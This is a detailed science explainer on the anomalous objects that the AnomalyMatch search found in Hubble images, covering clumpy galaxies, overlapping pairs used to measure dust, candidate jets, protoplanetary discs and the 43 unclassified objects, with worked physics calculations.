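Collisional rings form only in a specific kind of encounter and soon fade, so their frequency could be used to estimate how often galaxies collide. If one galaxy in 10,000 has such a ring, and each ring is visible for 100 million years, then an average galaxy has one ring-making collision every trillion years. If rings last 300 million years, the rate is a third of that. The disputed ages of the Cartwheel and Arp 143 therefore make the collision rate uncertain.

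Astronomers also disagree about whether these rings were more common in the past. Galaxies interacted more often then, which should have produced more rings. But Vizgan and colleagues cite simulations in which rings form at a roughly constant rate, and a calculation in which they become more common towards the present. Rings may also be a biased sample of collisions, since they form only when a galaxy passes through a suitable disc near its centre.

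The two Hubble candidates can't help to decide this, for the same reasons that the catalogue can't give a merger rate.

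## Clumpy, distant and overlapping galaxies

A galaxy can look lopsided or seem to have two cores without having collided with anything. O'Ryan and Gómez put 78 objects that could be mistaken for mergers into three other classes: 11 clumpy galaxies, 28 objects labelled high-redshift and 39 overlapping pairs. Forty of the 78 are unreferenced.

### How a disc of gas breaks up

The knots of young stars in a clumpy galaxy resemble the star-forming regions of nearby spirals but are much larger and heavier. *The clumpy fraction of galaxies at z=1-9 with JADES* (Puskás, Tacchella and colleagues, 2026), a study of JWST images, reports a typical knot radius of about 1,500 light years.

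The leading explanation is that a disc with enough gas breaks up under its own gravity. In a small patch of the disc, random motions of the gas resist collapse, as pressure would. In a large patch, rotation resists it. But a patch of intermediate size can collapse if neither is strong enough. For a ripple in a thin disc of gas, the balance is:

ω² = κ² − 2πGΣ*k* + σ²*k*²

Σ is the mass of gas per unit area, σ is the spread of its random speeds and G is the gravitational constant. κ is the rate at which a gas cloud swings in and out when something nudges it off a circular orbit, and *k* is 2π divided by the distance between the ripple's crests. If ω² is positive, the ripple oscillates harmlessly. If ω² is negative, the ripple grows. The gravity term is the only negative one, and it has the greatest advantage at *k* = πGΣ/σ². Putting this value into the equation shows that some ripples grow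 whenever *Q* is less than 1, where:

*Q* = κσ / (πGΣ)

*Q* is named after Alar Toomre, who co-wrote the 1972 study of tidal tails. For gas near the Sun, reasonable values are a κ of 39 kilometres per second per kiloparsec, a σ of 10 kilometres per second and a Σ of 10 solar masses per square parsec. These give a *Q* of 2.9, so the gas is stable. A gas-rich disc in the early universe might have a κ of 57, a σ of 40 and a Σ of 200, which give a *Q* of 0.84. This disc is unstable because its Σ is twenty times higher, which outweighs the stabilising effect of its higher κ and σ.

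In this second disc, the fastest-growing ripple has crests about 12,000 light years apart. A clump that gathered the gas from a circle half that wide would start with about 500 million solar masses. *Clumps in High-Redshift Galaxies* (Zhu, Rieke and colleagues, 2026) found that most clumps contain only 10 to 100 million solar masses of stars. Some difference is expected, since only part of the gas turns into stars.

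The threshold of 1 is approximate because the formula assumes a smooth, thin, isolated disc. Early discs were turbulent and kept receiving new gas. Puskás's team cites simulations of such discs in which clumps form even where *Q* is as high as a few times this threshold.

### Clumps from mergers

A merger can also produce clumps. A small galaxy that falls into a larger one may remain visible as a bright knot, or the encounter may compress gas until it forms new stars.

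Puskás and colleagues tested whether mergers are frequent enough to explain the clumps in their sample of 24,064 galaxies. They took the rate of major mergers from an earlier count of close pairs in the same survey and multiplied it by how long the resulting clumps stay visible. At a redshift of 3, their fitted rate is 0.68 mergers per galaxy per billion years. If clumps last 100 million years, mergers should make about 7% of galaxies look clumpy at that redshift, and 21% at a redshift of 6. These are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that every merger makes visible clumps.

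Among galaxies of 1 to 10 billion solar masses, 30–65% were clumpy at redshifts of 3 to 5, while mergers could explain at most about 20%. Among the smallest galaxies in the sample, mergers could explain most or all of the clumps beyond a redshift of about 5 or 6. The team concludes that the breakup of discs is a more important cause of clumps in massive galaxies, while mergers may be the main cause in small, early ones.

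This conclusion depends heavily on how long clumps last. If they last 300 million years, the 20% limit becomes 60%, and mergers could explain nearly all the clumpy galaxies in the heavier group too. The comparison also leaves out minor mergers and stops at a redshift of 3. The team found more clumps in galaxies that look elongated, which fits the disc explanation poorly because clumps spread through a flat disc should be easiest to count when the disc is face-on. Interactions may have disturbed some of those galaxies, but the team can't exclude an observational bias.

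Chemical evidence favours fresh gas as the cause of the clumps. *Metal-Poor Gas Accretion Drives Giant Clump Formation at 0.6<z<2.6* (2026) reports that clumpy galaxies contain fewer heavy elements than other galaxies of the same mass, as they would if nearly pristine gas had recently fallen in, and suggests that this is a likelier cause than mergers. But small galaxies are also poor in heavy elements, so a captured satellite would look much the same chemically. *Metal-Poor Star-Forming Clumps in Cosmic Noon Galaxies* (2025) notes this problem and concludes that only measurements of motion can reliably distinguish satellites from clumps.

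### Whether clumps survive

How long clumps last also matters for how the bulges of spiral galaxies formed. A heavy clump should lose orbital energy through dynamical friction and sink to the centre, where its stars would join the bulge. Chugunov and Marchuk (2026), in *Clumps in spiral galaxies at z≲3*, say this takes up to about 500 million years. Clumps survive long enough to reach the centre in some simulations, but in others, radiation and supernovae from their own young stars destroy them within tens of millions of years.

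*Physical properties of star-forming clumps in nearby galaxies from CLAUDS and HSC-SSP* (2026) supports the view that clumps survive. Many of the clumps it describes are more than 100 million years old, and those closer to the centre of their galaxy tend to be older, as expected if clumps migrate inwards. A disc that formed from the inside outwards would show a similar pattern, but the paper argues that this cannot explain the whole trend. Zhu and colleagues found few young clumps near the centres of much more distant galaxies, which also fits inward migration, though their method detects faint clumps less reliably near the centre.

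The ages are uncertain because Zhu's team did not separate a clump's light from that of the disc around it, and older disc stars can make a clump seem older than it is. The masses are also uncertain because, as with the Cosmic Snake, a group of small clumps can look like a single massive one without a lens, according to *The MICADO first light imager for the ELT* (2026). Chugunov and Marchuk judge that observations have not decisively ruled out either short or long lifetimes. The heaviest clumps may well survive while most of the others break up, which would make clumps one of several sources of bulge stars.

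### The 11 clumpy galaxies

O'Ryan and Gómez distinguished clumpy galaxies from mergers by their undisturbed discs and several extra cores. They also noticed that many of the clumps lie in spiral arms, which they say a merger would destroy.

The position of the clumps can help distinguish a clumpy spiral galaxy from a merger. Chugunov and Marchuk measured 3,003 clumps in 159 spiral galaxies and found them concentrated towards the arms. But arms can survive a companion galaxy's first pass, as they have in the Whirlpool galaxy, so spiral arms are stronger evidence against a late merger than an early one.

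The number of bright spots is less reliable. Most clumpy galaxies in the sample of Puskás and colleagues have only one or two detectable clumps away from the centre. A galaxy with one such clump seems to have two cores, so O'Ryan could easily have labelled it a merger. Some of the 629 mergers may therefore be clumpy galaxies.

AnomalyMatch found only 11 clumpy galaxies, which is surprisingly few. At redshifts between 1 and 2, Puskás's team found clumps in about 55% of all their galaxies and in about 85% of those above 10 billion solar masses. But they used JWST, which can detect very faint clumps. In the most massive galaxies, a knot with about 0.2% of the galaxy's light could count as a clump. A knot that faint would hardly make a Hubble cutout look odd, so the 11 are probably striking examples of a common type.

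Confirming one requires a redshift and, as with suspected mergers, spectra from many points across the galaxy.

### How redshift changes a galaxy's appearance

Distant galaxies look patchier in F814W because the filter records light that they emitted at shorter wavelengths. The table divides the filter's nominal 814 nanometres by 1 + *z* to give the emitted wavelength. (With the true centre of 833, the value at a redshift of 1 is 417 instead of 407.)

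| Redshift | Emitted wavelength (nanometres) | Kind of light | Dimming of each patch of the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 814 | Near-infrared | None |
| 0.5 | 543 | Green | 5 times |
| 1 | 407 | Violet | 16 times |
| 2 | 271 | Ultraviolet | 81 times |

Old stars supply much of a galaxy's near-infrared light and are spread fairly evenly through its disc. Hot young stars dominate at 407 nanometres and below, and they occur in knots. If a patch of old disc emits 100 units of near-infrared light and 20 of violet, a knot of young stars that adds 20 units of near-infrared and 40 of violet makes the patch 1.2 times as bright in the near-infrared but three times as bright in violet. An ordinary disc with a few such knots can therefore look smooth at redshift 0 and ragged at redshift 1.

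As the last column of the table shows, the expansion of the universe also reduces the light received from each patch of a galaxy by a factor of (1 + *z*)⁴. The faint outer disc can therefore disappear into the background while the bright knots remain, so one galaxy looks like several fragments. The cutouts' contrast settings also hide faint features, which makes this worse.

These effects do not explain all the irregularity. *Quantifying the inside-out formation of disk galaxies at 1.5≤z≤3.0* (2026) notes that clumpy and disturbed-looking discs become more common in Hubble images beyond a redshift of 1.5, and early discs did contain more gas. At redshifts of 1 to 2, Puskás's team also found clumps about as often in light emitted at 550 nanometres as at 400. But they cite a survey in emitted near-infrared light that found only about 10% of galaxies clumpy at a redshift of 1. The surveys define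 clumps differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the stars are spread more evenly than the violet light.

### The 28 "high-redshift" galaxies

The label "high-redshift" mostly describes image quality. O'Ryan and Gómez gave it to high-scoring sources that were barely detectable and looked disturbed, and did not try to classify their shapes further. Their paper lists the class as *z* > 1, although the search used no redshifts. Seven of the 28 sources have references, and the researchers found these seven to be small, clumpy and representative of distant galaxies. The evidence for the other 21 is their resemblance to those seven, but a dim dwarf galaxy much closer to us could look similar.

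The researchers therefore did not really distinguish these sources from mergers. Some may be mergers, since mergers could account for many of the clumpy shapes among small, early galaxies. This class is also hard to separate from the 163 nominal sources, because most of those are very small objects that might be merging.

Whether these galaxies count as anomalies depends on which galaxies they are compared with. O'Ryan and Gómez define an anomaly as an object whose shape deviates notably from the general population, and their population mixes galaxies at all distances. De la Vega, Mobasher and colleagues (2025), in *The Fraction of Clumpy Galaxies in JADES Over 2<z<9*, found that among galaxies above a billion solar masses, the clumpy share rises from about 10% at a redshift of 7.75 to about 70% at 2.75. A clumpy galaxy at a redshift of 2.75 is therefore ordinary for its time, even though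 it may be rare among the cutouts. A fair test would compare each of the 28 galaxies with others of similar mass and redshift, in light emitted at the same wavelength.

If images through several filters exist, the distances should be fairly easy to check. A photometric redshift is precise enough to show whether a galaxy lies beyond a redshift of 1, since even an error of 0.25 would leave a galaxy measured at 1.5 above that limit. An image at about 1,630 nanometres would then show a galaxy at a redshift of 1 in the same emitted light that F814W records from a nearby one. If the galaxy looks smooth at that wavelength, patches of young stars probably caused its odd shape, but if it still looks disturbed, a merger is more likely.

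### Measuring dust with a galaxy behind

Overlapping pairs, which O'Ryan recognised by their nearly undistorted discs, contaminate merger catalogues. But astronomers can also use them to measure the front galaxy's dust, because it blocks some of the rear galaxy's light.

Keel, Manning and colleagues (2013), in *Galaxy Zoo: A Catalog of Overlapping Galaxy Pairs for Dust Studies*, give the formula:

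e^(−τ) = (overlap − front) / rear

"Overlap" is the brightness observed where the galaxies cover each other. "Front" and "rear" are the brightnesses each galaxy would have there alone, and τ is the optical depth, a measure of how opaque the dust is. If overlap is 9, front is 4 and rear is 10, the front galaxy lets through (9 − 4) / 10, or half, of the light from behind, and τ is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. Without dust, the overlap would have a brightness of 14.

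Astronomers can't measure the 4 and the 10 directly, because the two galaxies' light is mixed where they overlap. They estimate each from the matching point on the opposite side of the same galaxy, which assumes that both galaxies are symmetrical. Robertson, Holwerda and colleagues (2024), in *Ground- and Space-Based Dust Observations of VV 191 Overlapping Galaxy Pair*, call this the method's main uncertainty. If an unnoticed spiral arm makes the front galaxy's true brightness 5 instead of 4, τ becomes 0.92. The same error matters much less when the rear galaxy is bright. If the brightness is 54 in the overlap, 4 for the front galaxy and 100 for the rear one, τ is again 0.69, and changing the 4 to 5 raises it only to 0.71. The ideal pair is therefore a face-on, regular spiral that half covers a bright, smooth elliptical.

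The method works however cold the dust is. Far-infrared telescopes detect dust by its own glow, so they can miss the coldest grains, and their images are less sharp.

Keel and Manning's team built their catalogue from about 7,000 suggestions by Galaxy Zoo volunteers. They rejected pairs with obvious tidal features and kept 1,990. They confirmed a pair only if its redshifts differed by more than 0.008, or about 2,400 kilometres per second, which rules out an interaction. Both redshifts were available for 494 pairs, and 218 of those passed. Many of the other pairs may still be unrelated, since the test is deliberately strict.

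### VV 191 and dust corrections

VV 191, a spiral in front of an elliptical, has nearly the ideal geometry for measuring dust. In *JWST's PEARLS: dust attenuation and gravitational lensing in the backlit-galaxy system VV 191*, Keel, Windhorst and colleagues (2022) combined JWST and Hubble images of it and traced dust lanes far beyond the bright spiral arms, to a sharp edge about 70,000 light years from the centre. Outside that edge, average transmission was within 0.4% of 100%, which is a good check on the method. Smaller areas differed from 100% by up to 1.5%, probably because the galaxies are not perfectly symmetrical.

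Astronomers chose VV 191 because its two redshifts, then listed as 0.037 and 0.051, seemed to rule out an interaction. Newer values are 0.0513 and 0.0514, a difference of about 30 kilometres per second, so the pair would now fail that redshift test. The team now infers from the galaxies' undisturbed shapes that they are at least 130,000 light years apart along our line of sight. This inference is reasonable, but two galaxies approaching each other for the first time would also look undisturbed.

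Dust measurements matter because astronomers infer a galaxy's mass and rate of star formation from its light. Ultraviolet light reveals young stars, and dust blocks it especially well. If dust blocks half of that light and astronomers don't correct for it, their estimate of the star-formation rate will be half the true value. Dust also reddens starlight, so a young, dusty galaxy can look older than it is, which distorts the estimate of its mass.

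The optical depth measured from an overlapping pair must be converted before it can correct the front galaxy's own light for dust, because light from the disc's stars crosses only part of the disc, while light from behind crosses all of it. If stars and dust are evenly mixed and scattering is ignored, the share of starlight that escapes from a face-on disc is (1 − e^(−τ)) / τ, where τ is the optical depth. When τ is 0.69, 72% of the disc's own light escapes, compared with 50% of the light from behind.

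Corrections usually start from the reddening, the extra dimming of blue light compared with yellow-green. Astronomers multiply it by a factor, *R*, to get the total dimming. The Milky Way's average *R* is 3.1, but Keel and Windhorst's team found about 2.0 for the outer disc of VV 191's spiral. For a reddening of 0.3 magnitudes, the observed brightness is multiplied by 2.4 if *R* is 3.1 but only 1.7 if *R* is 2.0, so using the Milky Way's value would make the galaxy seem about 35% too bright. One disc can't show which value is typical, but using the same *R* for every galaxy risks errors like this.

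Robertson and colleagues used VV 191 to test another common method of measuring dust, which compares two of hydrogen's emission lines. Dust dims the bluer line more, so the ratio of the two indicates how much dust there is. In the dustier regions, this method gave about twice as much dimming as the light from behind did. The lines come from gas around young stars, where dust is often concentrated, so applying the result to all the starlight would overcorrect for dust. *Evidence for Shallow Nebular Attenuation Curves and Patchy Dust Geometry at z~2* (2026) also finds patchy dust in massive early galaxies, and reports that the choice of dust rule can greatly change estimates of their star-formation rates.

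### The 39 overlapping pairs

The Hubble pairs add little to the total number known. Butrum, Holwerda and colleagues (2026), in *Overlap Zoo Beta*, count about 2,400 earlier pairs suitable for dust studies. They asked volunteers to sort 2,380 candidates from a ground-based survey and classified 765 as overlapping pairs. Only about four people looked at each candidate, and 23% needed a tie-break, so some of these labels are uncertain too.

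The 39 pairs could be more useful for studying how dust in galaxies has changed over time. Most pairs in the 2013 catalogue are nearby, with a typical redshift of about 0.07. O'Ryan and Gómez's pairs fit inside cutouts 7.5 arcseconds wide, while the centres of VV 191's two galaxies are 20 arcseconds apart. Many of the 39 are therefore probably more distant, though some may just be small. Astronomers would first need redshifts to show that the two galaxies in a pair are well separated and that the dusty one is in front. The F814W image could then give τ at one wavelength for the most symmetrical pairs, but measuring *R* would require images through other filters.

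## Jets, active nuclei, supernovae and planet-forming discs

Astronomers can seldom identify the objects in five of the catalogue's smallest classes from one image, as they often can with mergers and overlapping pairs. O'Ryan therefore relied heavily on published work for these 26 objects.

| Class | Number | What an image can show | What earlier papers supplied | Still candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
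| Galaxy with a jet | 13 | A short streak or blob beside the core | Two known jets, for comparison | 11 |
| Galaxy with an active nucleus | 8 | A bright point at the centre | References for four or seven | 4 or 1 |
| Galaxy with a supernova | 2 | An extra point of light | The identification of both | 0 |
| Submillimetre galaxy | 1 | Starlight that escapes the dust | The identification | 0 |
| Edge-on protoplanetary disc | 2 | A dark lane between two lobes | The identification of both | 0 |

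### Why jets shine in visible light

Most large galaxies have a black hole of millions or billions of solar masses at the centre. Some of these black holes produce two narrow jets of particles as gas falls towards them, and the jets travel in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light. Jets are common in radio images but rare in visible light, where samples usually contain only tens.

The light comes from fast electrons. A magnetic field bends an electron's path into a spiral, and an electron that keeps changing direction gives off synchrotron radiation. Its typical frequency, in hertz, is:

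ν ≈ 4.2 × 10⁶ · B γ²

B is the strength of the magnetic field in gauss, and γ is the electron's energy divided by its rest energy. M87, a giant elliptical galaxy about 54 million light years away, has the best-studied optical jet. A typical estimate of the jet's magnetic field is 0.0003 gauss, roughly a thousandth of the Earth's. An electron needs a γ of about 540,000 to shine at 814 nanometres in that field.

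Electrons this energetic fade quickly, because the power they radiate grows with γ² while their energy grows only with γ. The time in which one loses half its energy, in seconds, is:

t ≈ 7.7 × 10⁸ / (B² γ)

The electron in M87 lasts about 500 years. An electron that radiates at a radio frequency of 5 gigahertz needs a γ of only 2,000 and lasts about 140,000 years, which helps explain why radio jets are much more common.

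M87's optical jet covers about 5,000 light years on the sky, but it is actually longer because it points roughly towards us. In 1999 John Biretta's team reported that features in Hubble images of the jet seemed to move at four to six times the speed of light. This is an illusion. In a year, a blob travelling at 99% of the speed of light, 15 degrees from our line of sight, moves 0.26 light years sideways and 0.96 light years closer to us. Light from the end of that year therefore arrives only 16 days after light from the start, so the blob seems to cover the sideways distance in 16 days, at nearly six times the speed of light. The measured speeds mean that the jet lies within about 19 degrees of our line of sight and is at least 15,000 light years long.

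An electron accelerated beside the black hole could not travel that far and still emit visible light. Time runs more slowly in gas moving this fast, which extends the electron's reach about sixfold, but only to some 3,000 light years. A magnetic field a quarter as strong would extend it another eightfold, so the visible light alone does not show that electrons are accelerated farther out. But knots along the jet also emit X-rays, which astronomers generally think are synchrotron radiation too. The electrons responsible last only about 20 years in the stronger field, and even with slowed time and the weaker field they would travel less than 1,000 light years. Something in the jet, perhaps shocks or sudden rearrangements of the magnetic field, must therefore accelerate electrons along the way, and the bright knots mark where this happens.

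### The 13 candidate jets

O'Ryan and Gómez describe their systems as much smaller than M87, often with "a small jet or object moving away from the galactic core". They infer this motion from the systems' appearance. Even a blob moving at an apparent six times the speed of light would take about 160 years to cross one Hubble pixel at a redshift of 0.3.

The other 11 labels depend on a resemblance to the two known jets, and that resemblance is based on few pixels. A jet with M87's apparent length would be about 17 pixels long at a redshift of 0.1 and four at a redshift of 1.

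Several ordinary objects can look like a short streak beside a bright core. A small companion galaxy or an unrelated background galaxy looks thin and straight when seen edge-on. A collision can pull out a narrow tail of stars or stretch a small satellite galaxy into a stream. A lensed arc can also look straight if only a short piece of it is bright. A streak on only one side does not help much to identify a jet. Most optical jets look one-sided because fast motion towards us brightens one jet and fast motion away dims the other, but companions and tails often look one-sided too.

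Hubble imaged a thin streak with the same camera and filter as the AnomalyMatch search, and Pieter van Dokkum's team interpreted it as a trail of gas and young stars behind a runaway black hole. *Super-massive black hole wake or bulgeless edge-on galaxy?* (2023) argues instead that the streak is an edge-on galaxy with no central bulge. It compares the streak with IC 5249, a nearby galaxy of this type, whose rotation curve resembles the streak's pattern of velocities without any rescaling. Whichever explanation is right, the dispute depended on velocity measurements, which the 13 candidates lack.

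To confirm a jet, astronomers can look for a radio jet aligned with the streak. Large radio surveys blur details smaller than a couple of arcseconds, so a match there would suggest an active black hole without showing that the streak is its jet. Polarisation is better evidence, because a jet's synchrotron light can be tens of per cent polarised, while starlight is hardly polarised. A spectrum would also help, because a jet's spectrum is smooth, while a companion galaxy's contains lines from stars and gas.

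### The eight active nuclei

In an active nucleus, gas heats up as it spirals towards a black hole, and it can outshine the whole galaxy from a region less than a light year across. O'Ryan and Gómez recognised active nuclei by a bright central point, but such a point can have other causes. At a redshift of 0.1, one Hubble pixel covers about 300 light years, so a compact star cluster at the centre would also look like a point. So would a Milky Way star in front of the galaxy's core.

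The paper's text and table differ on whether seven or four of the eight galaxies have references, so it is safer to check each galaxy's status in the released file.

A spectrum usually shows whether a galaxy's nucleus is active. Radiation from an active nucleus strips more electrons from nearby atoms than starlight does, which changes the relative strengths of the emission lines. Gas close to the black hole may also move towards and away from us at thousands of kilometres per second, which broadens the lines. A speed of 3,000 kilometres per second spreads hydrogen's line at 656.3 nanometres by about 6.6 nanometres to each side.

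The count of eight does not show how common active nuclei are, because an image reveals only those that are bright and not hidden by dust. O'Ryan and Gómez suspect that even the false positive in their saliency test may have an active nucleus. The sample is also far too small to test whether mergers or ram pressure feed black holes.

### Supernova hosts and the submillimetre galaxy

A supernova looks like an extra star in or beside its galaxy, as does a foreground star or a compact cluster. Astronomers identify supernovae from their spectra or, because they fade over months, by comparing images from different dates. O'Ryan had neither spectra nor images from different dates and relied on earlier papers. The "supernova remnant" in the data release would be a different kind of object, the cloud of debris that spreads for thousands of years after an explosion.

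In a submillimetre galaxy, dust absorbs most of the light from rapid star formation and re-emits it at much longer wavelengths. Dust at 35 degrees above absolute zero glows most strongly at about 0.08 millimetres, and at a redshift of 3 the expansion of the universe stretches that wavelength to 0.33 millimetres. An F814W image records only the starlight that escapes, which may look like a faint, irregular galaxy. Besides the one that O'Ryan and Gómez knew from the literature, the mergers or "high-redshift" galaxies could include others that only observations at longer wavelengths would reveal.

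### The dark lane and the two lobes

A protoplanetary disc lasts for the first few million years of its star's life. When we see the disc from the side, its dense middle hides the star and appears as a dark lane. Starlight still reaches the upper and lower surfaces, where small grains scatter some of it towards us and make two bright lobes. This butterfly shape is reflected starlight, though O'Ryan and Gómez describe it as "secondary emission" in CERN Courier. They also mention a jet, but not every disc has a visible one. Wolff, Duchêne and colleagues (2021), in *The Anatomy of an Unusual Edge-on Protoplanetary Disk I. Dust Settling*, saw none in Hubble images of the disc Oph 163131.

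Other objects can have a similar shape, including an edge-on galaxy with a dust lane and a planetary nebula, the gas that a dying star throws off. Berghea, Bayyari and colleagues (2024), in *Dracula's Chivito*, describe a disc that earlier catalogues had listed as a possible young star, a possible planetary nebula and an active nucleus. The last label came from its infrared colours. The team found the disc by chance in images from a ground-based survey while studying how candidate active nuclei vary. (A chivito is a Uruguayan sandwich, and one of the discoverers grew up in Transylvania.)

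The lobes of Dracula's Chivito span about 11 arcseconds, more than those of any other known disc. In *High-resolution Pan-STARRS and SMA observations of IRAS 23077+6707*, Monsch, Lovell and colleagues (2024) found that the object's gas moves as expected for a disc orbiting a star, which is much stronger evidence of a disc than the shape alone. The distance is poorly known, so the true size and mass are also uncertain. Berghea's team adopted a distance of about 1,000 light years and fitted a rough model with a disc of 0.2 solar masses, or about 210 Jupiter masses. NASA uses a similar distance but gives only 10 to 30 Jupiter masses.

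One lobe is about five times as bright as the other. The near side of a slightly tilted disc should look brighter, so Berghea and colleagues used the ratio to estimate that the disc is about eight degrees from exactly edge-on. Another disc, the Flying Saucer, is a reason for caution about this method. In *JWST Imaging of Edge-on Protoplanetary Disks. V. Flux Ratio Reversal*, Ma, Stapelfeldt and colleagues (2026) found that its lower lobe is more than twice as bright as the upper one in F814W, but the upper lobe is 1.8 times as bright as the lower at 4.6 micrometres. Their models could not reproduce this reversal with a single tilt, but could when the inner disc was tilted eight degrees relative to the outer one.

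Hubble's pictures of Dracula's Chivito also show long filaments on only one side. Berghea's team had interpreted the faint outer filaments as remains of the cloud from which the star formed. NASA suggests instead that gas recently fell in or that the disc interacted with its surroundings. A similar disc, Gomez's Hamburger, has filaments on both sides. *The ALMA View of the Edge-on Gomez's Hamburger System* (2026) argues that these filaments are part of the disc, because they extend about as far as its gas.

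### How dust settles before planets form

An edge-on view shows how high dust sits above the disc's midplane, which is hard to measure from any other angle. The star's gravity pulls gas and dust towards the midplane. Pressure holds the gas up, and the gas carries small grains with it. Larger grains slip through the gas and sink unless turbulence stirs them up.

Astronomers can follow this by observing at several wavelengths. Visible and infrared images show small grains near the surface, and ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, detects the glow of grains about a millimetre across. Astronomers describe the thickness of each layer by its scale height, the height at which the density has fallen to about 61% of its value in the middle of the layer. The scale height of the gas is typically about 10 astronomical units (au, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) at 100 au from the star.

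In the Flying Saucer, the dark lane is 0.69 arcseconds thick in F814W and 0.55 arcseconds thick at 7.7 micrometres. Its thickness hardly changes between wavelengths of 0.5 and 1 micrometre, although a model with many very small grains predicts steady thinning. Ma and colleagues conclude that many of the smallest grains have grown, and that grains up to at least 3 micrometres remain suspended throughout the disc's height. But their main model makes the lane about 25% too thin at 7.7 micrometres. A different mixture of grain sizes corrects this but makes the layer of millimetre grains too thick.

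Tazaki, Ménard and colleagues found the same separation in a disc called HH 30 (*JWST Imaging of Edge-on Protoplanetary Disks. IV. Mid-infrared Dust Scattering*, 2024). Grains of about 3 micrometres sit high in the disc, while millimetre-sized grains lie in a flat layer with a scale height of at least 1 au.

The dust layer is thinner still in Oph 163131. *A highly settled disk around Oph 163131* (Villenave, Stapelfeldt and colleagues, 2022) reports two rings of millimetre grains with a gap between them. The rings are about 32 au apart, but the disc is only six degrees from edge-on, so this distance appears as about 3 au in the direction of the tilt, and a thick layer of dust would have hidden the gap. The team's models require a scale height of 0.5 au or less at 100 au from the star.

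Settling matters because it concentrates the material for planets. If a disc has 1 gram of dust for every 100 grams of gas, and nearly all the dust sinks into a layer a twentieth as thick as the gas, that layer has about 1 gram of dust for every 5 grams of gas. In one leading theory, pebbles can clump into larger bodies only where there is about as much dust as gas by mass, and rings could help to reach that ratio. Villenave and colleagues calculate that in such a thin layer a planet of ten Earth masses could grow within 10 million years, even beyond 50 au from its star.

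The timing of settling is less clear. *Early Planet Formation in Embedded Disks (eDisk). XXV. Inclination-Induced Minor-Axis Brightness Asymmetries* (2026) reports limited settling in young discs that are still inside their birth clouds. But Tazaki and colleagues cite an older disc that also shows little settling, so age alone cannot explain it.

### Why the search found no new discs

The AnomalyMatch search set out to find edge-on discs. It found two, but earlier papers had already described both, although NASA lists edge-on discs among the search's "additional discoveries".

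Astronomers normally find these discs before Hubble observes them. A star hidden by its disc is unusually faint in visible light, while the warm dust shines in the infrared. Angelo, Duchene and colleagues (2023), in *Demographics of Protoplanetary Disks*, describe how an earlier team used this pattern to choose targets for Hubble. About half were edge-on discs, adding a dozen and bringing the known total to about three dozen, though O'Ryan and Gómez put the largest samples at 25. Oph 163131 was one of the targets, and Hubble observed it on 4 March 2012 to image its disc, using the same camera and filter as the images AnomalyMatch searched.

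Many other discs are missing from the searched images. The F814W images of HH 30 date from 1998 and 2008, and the one of the Flying Saucer dates from 2007. Hubble took all three with an older camera, either before astronauts installed the Advanced Camera for Surveys or while its wide-field channel was out of service. NASA (2025) dates the F814W image of Dracula's Chivito to February 2025 and attributes it to a third camera.

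More discs remain to be found. Angelo and colleagues simulated a realistic population and predicted that 6.2% of protoplanetary discs should be recognisable as edge-on, which implies several dozen undiscovered ones in nearby star-forming regions. But Hubble is unlikely to have photographed many of them by accident. The 10,000 camera fields cover at most about 31 square degrees, less than 0.1% of the sky. If 50 undiscovered discs were spread evenly over the sky, the expected number in those fields would be about 0.04. The discs are concentrated in star-forming regions, so the actual number depends on how much of those regions the camera covered. Even if it had covered 1% of them, the expected number would be only 0.5, and a perfect search would probably have found none.

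## Objects that fit no class

O'Ryan could identify some of the rarest objects only because earlier papers had explained them. When he could not classify an object from the literature or its shape, he labelled it "odd" if it was a distorted but recognisable galaxy (164 objects) and "unknown" if he could not place it at all (43 objects).

### The 164 odd galaxies

Many of the odd galaxies belong to clusters. O'Ryan and Gómez show ten examples and suggest that other cluster members may have distorted them through "harassment", the combined effect of many fast encounters. At 1,500 kilometres per second, a galaxy crosses 100,000 light years in about 20 million years. At 300 kilometres per second, a more typical speed for a pair about to merge, it takes 100 million years. A fast neighbour therefore has a fifth of the time to pull on a galaxy's stars, and one pass does little damage. But many passes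 over billions of years can bend a disc without leaving an obvious partner or tail.

These galaxies also lack the bright leading edge that O'Ryan required of a jellyfish galaxy. Others are irregular galaxies outside clusters. Because its training data included many mergers, the network unsurprisingly gave high scores to galaxies that merely look disturbed. Most of the unclassified objects probably show mild effects of familiar processes.

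### The 43 unknown objects

O'Ryan and Gómez also show ten of the 43 unknown objects. They think many of the 43 could be galaxies losing gas to ram pressure, but these lie outside dense clusters, so they didn't meet the criteria for jellyfish galaxies. Others have curved shapes that match no class. The researchers say some may not be galaxies, and that their own expertise in other kinds of object is limited.

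The first suggestion is reasonable but needs checking, because outside clusters, most stripping candidates that astronomers pick from images turn out to be something else. If the second suggestion is right for some objects, they could be clouds of gas around young or dying stars in the Milky Way.

ESA and NASA released a picture of one of the 43 objects. In CERN Courier, the two researchers compare the object to the Starship Enterprise. ESA/Hubble calls it a "bi-polar galaxy" and describes a small, blotchy disc with two arcs that leave the top, curve out to either side and rejoin the galaxy at the bottom, forming two open lobes. NASA describes it as a face-on spiral with faint, broad arcs to its left and right.

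The object is probably a galaxy. It lies in the constellation Cetus, about 61 degrees from the plane of the Milky Way, and gas clouds around young stars are scarce that far from the plane. The release gives no redshift, so the object's size is unknown. The picture is 7.8 arcseconds across, which would be about 47,000 light years at a redshift of 0.1 and about 200,000 at a redshift of 1. The lobes could be loops of stars from a small galaxy that the larger one tore apart, or spiral arms that curve round until they nearly close, but the picture alone isn't enough to tell which.

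### What "unclassifiable" means

One astronomer, working mainly from shapes in greyscale images, could not fit these 43 objects into a fixed list of classes. Another specialist might recognise some of them at once. The number also depends on the list. If it included a class for stripped galaxies outside clusters, many of the objects might fit there.

NASA writes that several dozen objects "defied existing classification schemes entirely", although O'Ryan and Gómez tried only their own scheme. Live Science's *Hundreds of new 'anomalies' in Hubble data defy explanation* says that some of the objects "cannot be explained by science". Nobody has published a spectrum or a model of any of the 43 objects, so no attempt to explain them has failed, and they are not evidence of new physics.

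As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published an identification of any of the 43 objects. In their latest statement, in CERN Courier in March 2026, the researchers said all 43 remained unknown. An astronomer could still publish on one of them under another catalogue name without mentioning AnomalyMatch, so it is worth searching again by position for any particular object.

### How to investigate one

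The sensible order is to start with the cheapest checks. The costs below are rough.

| Step | What it can rule out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare separate exposures | Detector faults, stray reflections, passing satellites | An hour or so with archive images |
| Widen the field | A fragment of a larger object | Minutes |
| Check other filters and telescopes | Explanations that predict the wrong colour, or X-rays or radio waves that are absent | Hours if the images exist, otherwise new telescope time |
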